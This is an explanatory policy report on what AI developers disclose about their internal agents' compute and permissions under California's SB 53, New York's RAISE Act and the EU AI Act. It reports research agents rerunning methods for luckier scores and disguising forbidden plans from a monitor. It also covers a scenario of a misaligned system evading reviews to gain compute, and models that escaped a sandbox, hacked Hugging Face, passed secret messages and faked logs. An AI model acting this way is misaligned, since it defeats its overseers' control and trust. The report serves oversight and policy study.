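# Reporting the compute and permissions that AI developers give their internal AI agents

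## Internal AI agents, their compute and their permissions

An internal AI agent is an AI system that a developer uses inside its own company for multi-step work, such as writing software, running experiments or preparing training data for the next model. The developer may also sell the same model to the public. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent can work for hours. To do this, it needs compute (processing work on AI chips) and permissions (the actions that the company's systems let it take, with or without a person's approval).

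Outsiders know little about the compute or permissions that AI developers give their internal agents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, requires quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law does not specify what a developer must disclose about the use itself.

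### A research task from assignment to result

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one such task in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the job of training faults out of small, freely available language models. One of the ten faults was deception, which here means stating something under pressure that the model "knows" is false.

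Four agents first search the research literature and write a shared survey of known methods. Five research agents then work in parallel. Each starts with a briefing that gives the fault to fix, the benchmarks (standard tests) that will measure progress, the model's starting scores and a list of rules. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of what the other four have tried, searches the web, ranks a few ideas and writes up the best one as a short paper before there are any results. It then submits its code. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and approves it only if the training data contains nothing from the benchmarks and nothing generated by the agent itself or by any larger or frontier model. Another monitor checks that the paper matches the code.

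With approval, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. A separate program scores the trained model and disqualifies the method if the model's general ability has clearly dropped. The score appears on the leaderboard, and the agent opens a fresh session with a memory file of its earlier attempts. The cycle repeats until 48 hours have passed or the scores stop rising.

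The version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) hosted by Anthropic reports that the agents working on deception tried 163 methods, the best of which closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. That figure slightly overstates the method's performance because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. People chose the tests and wrote the rules beforehand, but Anthropic says that during the run a monitoring agent read every method before it was run.

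In a task closer to a developer's core business, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

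### Two definitions of internal deployment

Both experiments used a Claude model for Anthropic's own research, but much of the literature defines internal deployment in a way that may exclude them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines the term as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording and adds that the system must be in operation rather than still under construction.

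Anthropic has released Claude Opus 4.8, so on a literal reading, a thousand copies of it running Anthropic's experiments would not count as internal deployment. A model would also leave the category on the day of its release, even if its work inside the company stayed the same. But Stix and colleagues refer to systems, which they take to include prompts and databases as well as the model. An in-house version of a public model, connected to the company's private code, could therefore count as a separate system used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper seem to rely on a reading like this, since one of their first examples is Claude Code, a programming agent that Anthropic also sells, set up with access to the company's own codebase.

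Charnock and colleagues drop the word "exclusively" for this reason. They define an internally deployed model as one that does privileged tasks inside the developer, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. The tasks they list are AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure. The deception study qualifies as safety research, regardless of who else can buy the model.

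This definition leaves out some internal uses too. Kwon and Casper mention companies that use AI to analyse private user behaviour or to tune the algorithms that hold users' attention, and neither job is on the list, even if the model is only used inside the company. The list also omits political strategy, which matters in one of the Apollo scenarios, where an executive and a few trusted researchers use an unreleased system for their own ends. Charnock and colleagues expect that any model exclusive to its developer will very likely do privileged work too, which is plausible for a general-purpose frontier model but not guaranteed. They prefer to call systems that outsiders cannot use "unreleased models", and treat the special risks of these systems, such as the difficulty of judging what a thief could do with one, as a related but distinct problem.

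The privileged-task definition works better for reporting compute and permissions, because an agent that can start training runs can still start them after the developer begins selling the model.

### Kinds and units of compute

There are at least four answers to how much compute the deception agents had, because they used two kinds of compute, and each kind has both a limit (the compute grant) and an amount actually used. The first kind is inference, the compute that a trained model uses to read and write, and Chen and colleagues put its cost at roughly $4 an hour per agent. The second is experiment compute, which runs the training jobs that the agents launch and should be counted separately.

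| Deception task | Most that the agents could use | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, five agents | 240 agent-hours, about $960 | Less, if scores levelled off before 48 hours |
| Experiment compute, one H200 per agent | 240 GPU-hours | About 82 GPU-hours (163 methods at half an hour each) |

The figure of 240 GPU-hours is based on the assumption that each agent trains one method at a time and does nothing else for two days. The calculations exclude the survey-writing agents, the monitors and the scoring. On those assumptions, the agents used about a third of the compute available to them. The compute used is the right figure for describing what happened, but the amount granted is better for judging danger because it limits what an agent could do without further approval.

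These numbers are tiny, and they are for target models with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The Opus checkpoint was a production-scale model, so each of the fifty-odd attempts on it presumably used far more than one chip.

The unit used to report compute also matters. Floating-point operations (FLOP) are individual calculations. Counting them puts training and inference on one scale and allows comparison between chips, but a company usually has to estimate the count. Nvidia rates the H200 at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so one chip can perform at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 30 minutes, and real jobs reach only part of the rated speed. GPU-hours measure how long a job occupies AI chips, which are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). They are simple to log, but a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one.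 Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Counting them is a natural way to measure an agent's own activity, but it leaves out the jobs the agent launches.

A model's share of internal use can differ a good deal depending on the unit. If an unreleased model and a public model one tenth its size each handle half of a company's internal tokens, the unreleased model's share is 50% in tokens and about 91% in FLOP, because the computation per token grows roughly with the size of the model.

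Dollar figures are easy to understand, but they can combine different costs. In an earlier Anthropic project, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine Claude agents for 800 cumulative hours on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as supervisor. This cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. According to Anthropic, the total covered "tokens and model training expenses", so it doesn't show how much was spent on the agents and how much on their experiments. The $22 is also not comparable with the $4 in the later study, which covers only inference. Spending doesn't track results very closely either. The agents did far better than the researchers' own attempts on small models, but when the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production infrastructure, the gain was within the noise.

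### Authority

A report of an agent's compute should also describe its permissions, because the agent could spend the same eighty GPU-hours on a two-billion-parameter test model or inside the training pipeline of the next Claude. Stix and colleagues sort permissions into three categories, which they acknowledge are loose: access (reading code and data, using chips), write (producing new code or tools) and execute (putting changes into effect, for instance by merging its own code into the company's). Kwon and Casper add the ability to launch training runs, which developers never grant to the systems they offer externally.

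The deception agents had narrow permissions. They could start a training job only after approval, any edit to the code cancelled that approval, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden test data. Wen and colleagues gave their agents broader permissions. Each agent worked in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), could train models at any time and could submit answers for scoring without limit.

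In the deception study, the monitor had the most consequential permission, because no method could go ahead without its approval. It trained nothing and used only the inference needed to read code. Across all ten faults, it decided whether to approve 1,601 methods, which would take about 800 GPU-hours to train at half an hour each. An agent that approves other agents' work can control far more compute than it uses, and a report that gave only the compute each agent used would list it near the bottom.

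Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent used its grant to rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, and none of those attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard. A count of GPU-hours would not distinguish any of this from honest work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose supplementing the amounts with a permission list that records which actions AI systems may take and what human approval each one needs.

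### Why outsiders want to know

Most of the reasons appear in Apollo Research's April 2025 report. In it, Stix and colleagues conceded that there was no public evidence about the resources and permissions of internal systems, so their arguments are scenarios rather than findings.

In one scenario, a developer gives a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from what its makers intended) the broad mission of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of the training pipeline to a third. Impressed, the developers give it harder work, more resources and more autonomy, and it learns that it benefits from working around reviews and securing extra compute. At first it gets compute through ordinary delegation, much as a good employee gets a bigger budget, so it doesn't need to break in anywhere. A record of growing grants would therefore be ambiguous evidence of misalignment, since a trustworthy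 system's grants would grow in the same way.

People could also exploit the same arrangement. Corporate abuse normally requires many people and leaves a paper trail, but Stix and colleagues worry that a few insiders with unrestricted access to a very capable system could carry it out without others' help and without leaving records. For this risk, the total amount of compute matters less than who directs it.

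Internal agents could also speed up AI research without outsiders noticing. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the same performance takes a third of the training compute a year later. They suppose that internal agents raise this to nine times. An ordinary year's progress would then take half a year, since 9^0.5 = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it doubles the speed. At triple the speed, the yearly gain would be 27-fold and an ordinary year's progress would take four months. The calculation assumes the speed-up rather than deriving it from an amount of compute, so it illustrates what outsiders might miss but doesn't show that it is happening.

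Internal use of a model gives outsiders none of the signals that follow a release. After a release, people can use the model and see what it does, and Kwon and Casper also list user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Chip purchases may give no warning of a very rapid advance either, since Stix and colleagues think one could come almost entirely from better software. They also note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

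The argument is slightly overstated, because companies publish studies like the one on deception, employees talk, and an accident can have effects outside the company. But a government can hardly base its plans on voluntary disclosures or leaks. The point about chips also matters for reporting. If the number of chips stays level while agents take over more of the research, the change will show in how the company divides its chips between customers and its own projects, which only the company can see.

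### Audiences and rival views

A developer could report to the public, to a regulator in confidence, or to an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models. The choice affects how much the developer can safely disclose. Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing a jump in compute for internal use would expose a developer's strategy to competitors and might push them to speed up their own internal research. The researchers suggest giving the public a high-level summary and sending sensitive figures to regulators, or to evaluators under a non-disclosure agreement.

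People who want disclosure also disagree about its content. Some want the developer to report how much compute the agents get and for what, along with a list of their permissions. Others want the developer to assess the risk and defend its assessment, since a reader cannot judge from a count of GPU-hours whether the safeguards work. And some doubt any document that outsiders cannot check, and want independent inspectors to have access to the systems and records. Charnock and colleagues, who favour written reports, acknowledge that without such access a reader can confirm little beyond what the developer chooses to disclose. Much of the disagreement depends on whether outsiders can learn how much compute and permission the agents have been given, and whether they could learn it early enough to act.

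## What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a description of how they manage catastrophic risk, send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models, and report certain serious incidents. They do not have to state how much compute their internal agents have or what the agents may do without approval.

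### Who and what the law covers

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Almost all the duties that concern internal agents fall only on large frontier developers. Few models exceeded the compute threshold when the law passed. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) mentioned recent ones from OpenAI and xAI and expected other major developers to exceed it soon.

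A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model. In the incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
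- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly available, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in a company's share price. The part of the definition most relevant to internal agents is evading control. An agent that quietly took extra chips for a week would have evaded control, but this would be a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably contribute to harm that meets the definition's threshold.

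Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. A company that runs a model only for its own staff is therefore not deploying it, and does not have to publish the transparency report required with each new release. The Legislature called this "internal use" but did not define the term. On an ordinary reading, it covers both released and unreleased models above the training threshold. The law would not cover agents running on a smaller model.

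### The internal-use clauses

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, two of which concern internal use. Under item (4), the framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The Legislature did not define "extensively", so a developer can decide for itself how many agents count as extensive use. The developer does not have to publish the review or its outcome, so the requirement is weaker than Singer and Phillips-Robins suggest. They take the framework to explain why the company believes its safeguards are adequate.

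Item (10) covers how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. This item comes closest to covering permissions, since a developer would struggle to explain how it oversees its agents without mentioning what they can do unsupervised. But the explanation could be very general. A developer that promised human approval for "high-risk actions" in its framework would arguably comply without naming any of those actions.

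The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Section 22757.12(d) requires a large frontier developer to send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. The law doesn't require Cal OES to agree to the schedule. The obligation to carry out an assessment comes indirectly from the developer's duty to describe a process for assessing internal use and then follow it, rather than from this clause. A company whose framework provided for one assessment a year might therefore have nothing new to summarise in the other three quarters.

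Section 22757.13 requires Cal OES to set up a confidential channel for these summaries and a separate one for reports of critical safety incidents, which members of the public can also use. An incident report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use, which a developer could answer with a yes or no. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

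SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (its trained parameters), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

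This threshold is high enough that the law would probably not have required a report on the eight attempts by Anthropic's research agents to disguise a forbidden plan from their monitor. The attempts were deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, in an experiment not designed to elicit deception. But disguising a plan to retrain a model of a few billion parameters hardly demonstrates a greater risk of mass death.

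### Training compute and agents' compute

The only compute figure in SB 53's duties for developers is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which determines who is covered. A single H200 chip running at its rated speed would take about 28 million hours to reach that threshold. The agents in the deception task used about 82 H200-hours.

The threshold measures the compute used to make a model, not the compute used to run it, so even a large amount of agent activity might not affect the count. A developer could go from ten agents to a hundred thousand without changing the model's legal status. Some jobs that agents launch would count. If an agent fine-tuned a frontier model, for example, the compute would be added to that model's training total. But the developer doesn't have to report that total either. The transparency report for a new model covers matters such as its release date, languages,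 intended uses and restrictions, and a large frontier developer must add summaries of its risk assessments.

By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer. It must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The review could lead to a different threshold, but it does not extend to what developers put in their filings.

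The law sets no minimum content for a developer's internal-use summary, so the developer could include GPU-hours and a permission list or leave them out.

### Who may read a filing

Cal OES must restrict internal-use summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know". The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers can't get them through records requests. Incident reports and whistleblower reports are also exempt, but the law allows the Attorney General or Cal OES to send them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It doesn't include internal-use summaries in that provision. The law doesn't expressly prohibit sharing a summary with an official who needs to know, but it provides no way for legislators to obtain one.

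SB 53 permits officials to send incident reports to legislators and the governor but does not require it, although CalMatters (2025) reported that the reports will be sent. Officials who send them must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security risks.

From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report for the Legislature and the governor. It will contain anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, excluding anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law does not require the report to include any information from the internal-use summaries, or to state how many developers filed one.

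The law lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns permit, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not generally require them to record how much compute their agents use or who approved the agents' jobs.

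### False statements, penalties and whistleblowers

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. The ban should apply to confidential summaries too, because it is not limited to public statements. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Leaving a large increase in agents' compute out of a summary would therefore break the rule only if the omission made the account of the risk materially misleading and the good-faith exemption did not apply.

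A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to file a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, but this penalty clause does not apply to them.

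Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 prohibits a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

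SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who allocate chips might not meet this definition, even though they might know the most about agents' compute. California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported a violation, but increasing an agent's compute is not in itself a violation.

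### How the internal-use assessments became confidential

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required independent audits and let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of a developer's records, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025). After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency and noted that rules on internal deployment are common for high-risk emerging technologies. In July, Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, announced amendments based on that report (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

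At that stage, the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), published in August, lists section 22757.12(d) as "Internal use assessment publication". The amendments of 5 September replaced publication with confidential summaries for Cal OES. The text history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that the amendments also moved incident reporting from the Attorney General to Cal OES.

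The Assembly committee lists the loss of public disclosure among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee does not identify who objected to publishing the internal-use assessments. In the final text, the Legislature's stated reason is that the assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

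This explanation has some merit, because a detailed assessment could show an attacker where a company's safeguards are weak. But the law already let developers redact dangerous details from published documents, so the explanation doesn't show why the whole assessment had to be confidential.

The committee still considered the summaries important, because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release and transparency reports cover only released models. It is less clear whether legislators considered the work of reading the summaries. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) gives the Department of Justice's estimate of about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. It gives no figure for Cal OES, which had just taken over the reports. The estimate seems to date from an earlier version of the bill, which sent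 the reports to the Attorney General.

### A developer expands its agents' powers

Suppose a large frontier developer doubles the compute it gives its internal agents, which run on a frontier model, and lets them launch large training jobs without human approval. No incident follows.

| Clause | Must the developer file or publish anything? | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22757.12(a)(4), review before extensive internal use | No. It must carry out a review if its framework requires one | At the time set by its framework | The company |
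| 22757.12(a)(10) and (b), framework | Only if it materially changes the framework | Within 30 days of the change | The public, possibly with redactions |
| 22757.12(c), transparency report | Not for a change in internal use | With the next new or substantially modified model it deploys | The public, possibly with redactions |
| 22757.12(d), internal-use summary | Yes, if it has assessed the catastrophic risk from the change | Every three months or on its chosen schedule | Personnel with a need to know |
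| 22757.13(c), incident report | No, because there has been no incident | Not applicable | Nobody |
| 22757.13(g), Cal OES annual report | No. Cal OES writes it, and it would not include the change | Annually from January 2027 | The Legislature and the governor |

No clause requires the developer to report the doubling of compute in itself. The removal of human approval might become public, depending on what the developer had written in its framework. If it had promised that a person would approve every large job, it would have to keep that promise or publish a new version of the framework with a justification. If it had promised only "appropriate oversight", it could probably make the same change without publishing anything, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

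If a developer doubled the compute it gives its internal agents, the internal-use summary would be the most likely place for the change to appear. But the developer could report that it had assessed the risk from those agents and found it acceptable, without mentioning the added compute. It is debatable whether a summary with so little detail would comply. Even a fuller summary could arrive three months after the change, or later if the developer set its own schedule.

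If an agent then used its new powers to hide a dangerous training run from the company's monitors, the developer might have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. Cal OES could pass the report to other officials, and an anonymised version could appear in an annual report. The developer would have to say that internal use was involved, but not how much compute the agent had or who had removed the approval requirement.

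### The first year

The public can see little of how the law is working. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for submitting reports, links to a portal that accepts both incident reports and internal-use summaries, but it gives no count of filings and does not list the schedules that developers have chosen. In February 2026, little more than a month after the law took effect, Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that Senator Scott Wiener thought it too soon to judge the law's effectiveness. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was still "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Her remark suggests that even the legislator overseeing this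 area could not tell whether developers were complying, though it is not evidence that any of them broke the law.

Published frameworks are easier to check. The Legislature noted in the act that the major developers had already begun publishing them voluntarily. But SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes and justifies any material change. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

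The best-documented test of the incident rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal evaluation of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A Cal OES official told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to KQED, the law did not apply because it covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

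Both reasons go further than the law's text. Deception of the developer can qualify without any injury, and the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit that deception, whereas OpenAI had set out to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like an attempt to subvert monitoring. It is harder to say whether this demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe under the law, but there is a reasonable case that it did, since the same agents had just carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. METR published its findings after the August hearing, but Cal OES did not change its position in a later statement to Mission Local, saying the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

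OpenAI may have covered the risks of such tests in an internal-use summary, but the confidentiality rules keep the public from knowing. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. Mission Local does not say whether the investigation covers a possible violation of SB 53, and it reports no penalty.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against the year before. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections against models circumventing a developer's own security controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity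 incidents*, spoke to the head of an AI control company, who warned that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but said the safeguards might be needed anyway. Better monitoring might help a developer notice an agent misusing its permissions, but the proposal as reported would not require the developer to disclose those permissions or the agent's compute.

California can still change how it applies SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, treats the level of detail in frameworks and the handling of incident information as undecided. It also says California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. More detailed frameworks could make changes in agents' permissions easier to detect, but requiring developers to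 report those permissions or the agents' compute would probably take an amendment. Federal policy may limit what the state can do, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and a December 2025 executive order by President Trump discourages state regulation of AI.

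## What New York, the European Union and other governments require

New York has copied most of SB 53 and will apply its version from 1 January 2027. The European Union asks some developers how a model helps to build other models, but it is unclear whether its rules cover a model used only inside the company. None of these rules requires a developer to report how much compute its internal agents use. In 2023 the US government ordered companies to report on their compute, but the reports covered training runs and computing clusters rather than agents.

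### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 align the act with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, repeats California's undefined phrase "use it extensively internally". Large frontier developers must file the same internal-use summaries as in California, which can leave out GPU-hours and permissions.

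Developers must send the summaries every three months to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California it only has to tell Cal OES. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, so a summary for January to March 2027 should be due by 30 April.

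DIGIT may also pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. California's law has no such provision for summaries. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

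Under the act, any report that DIGIT passes on is exempt from public-records requests. The exemption for the copies DIGIT keeps is carelessly drafted. It covers internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption as the legislature intended, but a journalist could challenge it. From January 2028, DIGIT must also produce an annual report, which may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, within limits that protect trade secrets and security. It could include the number of developers that filed summaries.

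New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when a developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. New York also keeps California's 24-hour alert for imminent danger, but developers must still report the incident to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). New York uses California's definition of an incident. If DIGIT interprets that definition as narrowly as Cal OES did after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the shorter deadline would make no difference in a similar case.

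New York also requires large frontier developers to register, which California does not. Infobae reports that the portal opened on 10 November 2026 and that developers must register by 1 January. Each developer files a statement listing its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and renews it every two years or when the information materially changes. DIGIT publishes a list of the developers that have filed and can fine those that have not $1,000 a day. Developers pay for running the scheme, so DIGIT does not depend entirely on the state budget.

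None of the listed registration details concerns models or agents, but the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Section 1429 also lets DIGIT adopt regulations and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. New York could therefore plausibly use regulation to require a compute figure and a permission list, while California would probably need to amend its law. A developer might argue in court that the power to consider new requirements does not include the power to impose them.

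The New York act is weaker in other respects. Kwon and Casper point out that it has no whistleblower protections and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The act covers a model sold in the state, presumably including the company's internal use of it. An unreleased model that runs only in another state could fall outside the act, although one engineer using it from a New York office might bring it under the act.

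The state is also paying for independent testing at a new Binghamton University centre. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and up to $3 million for each later one.

### Whether EU law covers internal use

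The European Union's AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them, including by demanding documents and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

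For a model already on sale in Europe, these duties plainly apply. The dispute is about models that a company only uses itself. Matteo Pistillo, a co-author of the Apollo report, examined it in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), and Kwon and Casper draw on his analysis to argue that most such models are covered. Their argument has two steps:

- The act applies when a company puts an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use.
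- That definition concerns systems, while Article 55 concerns models. But Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

An internal agent is a model combined with tools and access to the company's infrastructure, so it would normally meet this description.

Developers could argue that the EU AI Act exempts their internal agents. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this covers experiments in safety research but not the use of AI to speed up commercial model development. On that view, Anthropic's deception agents might qualify, but an agent building the next Claude would not. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing only before a system is put into service, so it does not cover agents a company is already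 using.

Recital 97 also says that the duties for models should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its internal agents fall under this exception. But training a commercial model looks essential to selling it, and the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The case for covering frontier models is therefore stronger, although a recital only guides how courts read the act. Kwon and Casper describe the key boundaries as untested.

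The act's definition of "putting into service" refers to own use "in the Union", so an unreleased model used by engineers in San Francisco, on servers in Texas, may never be put into service in the EU. Even if the act covers internal use in principle, it could therefore exclude most of the agents at American companies.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can comply with the act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company that hasn't signed must still show by other means that it complies with the act.

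Signatories send a Model Report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes how the model has been used and is expected to be used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Nothing in the American state laws comes as close to requiring developers to report what their internal agents do. A full description for Claude Opus 4.8 would presumably cover its work as a researcher and as the monitor that approved other agents' methods. But a developer could write the description in a paragraph, without saying how many agents there were or what they could do unsupervised. Delaney and colleagues also point to an appendix that lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must assess. They cite another that requires protection against models stealing their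 own weights or carrying out sabotage.

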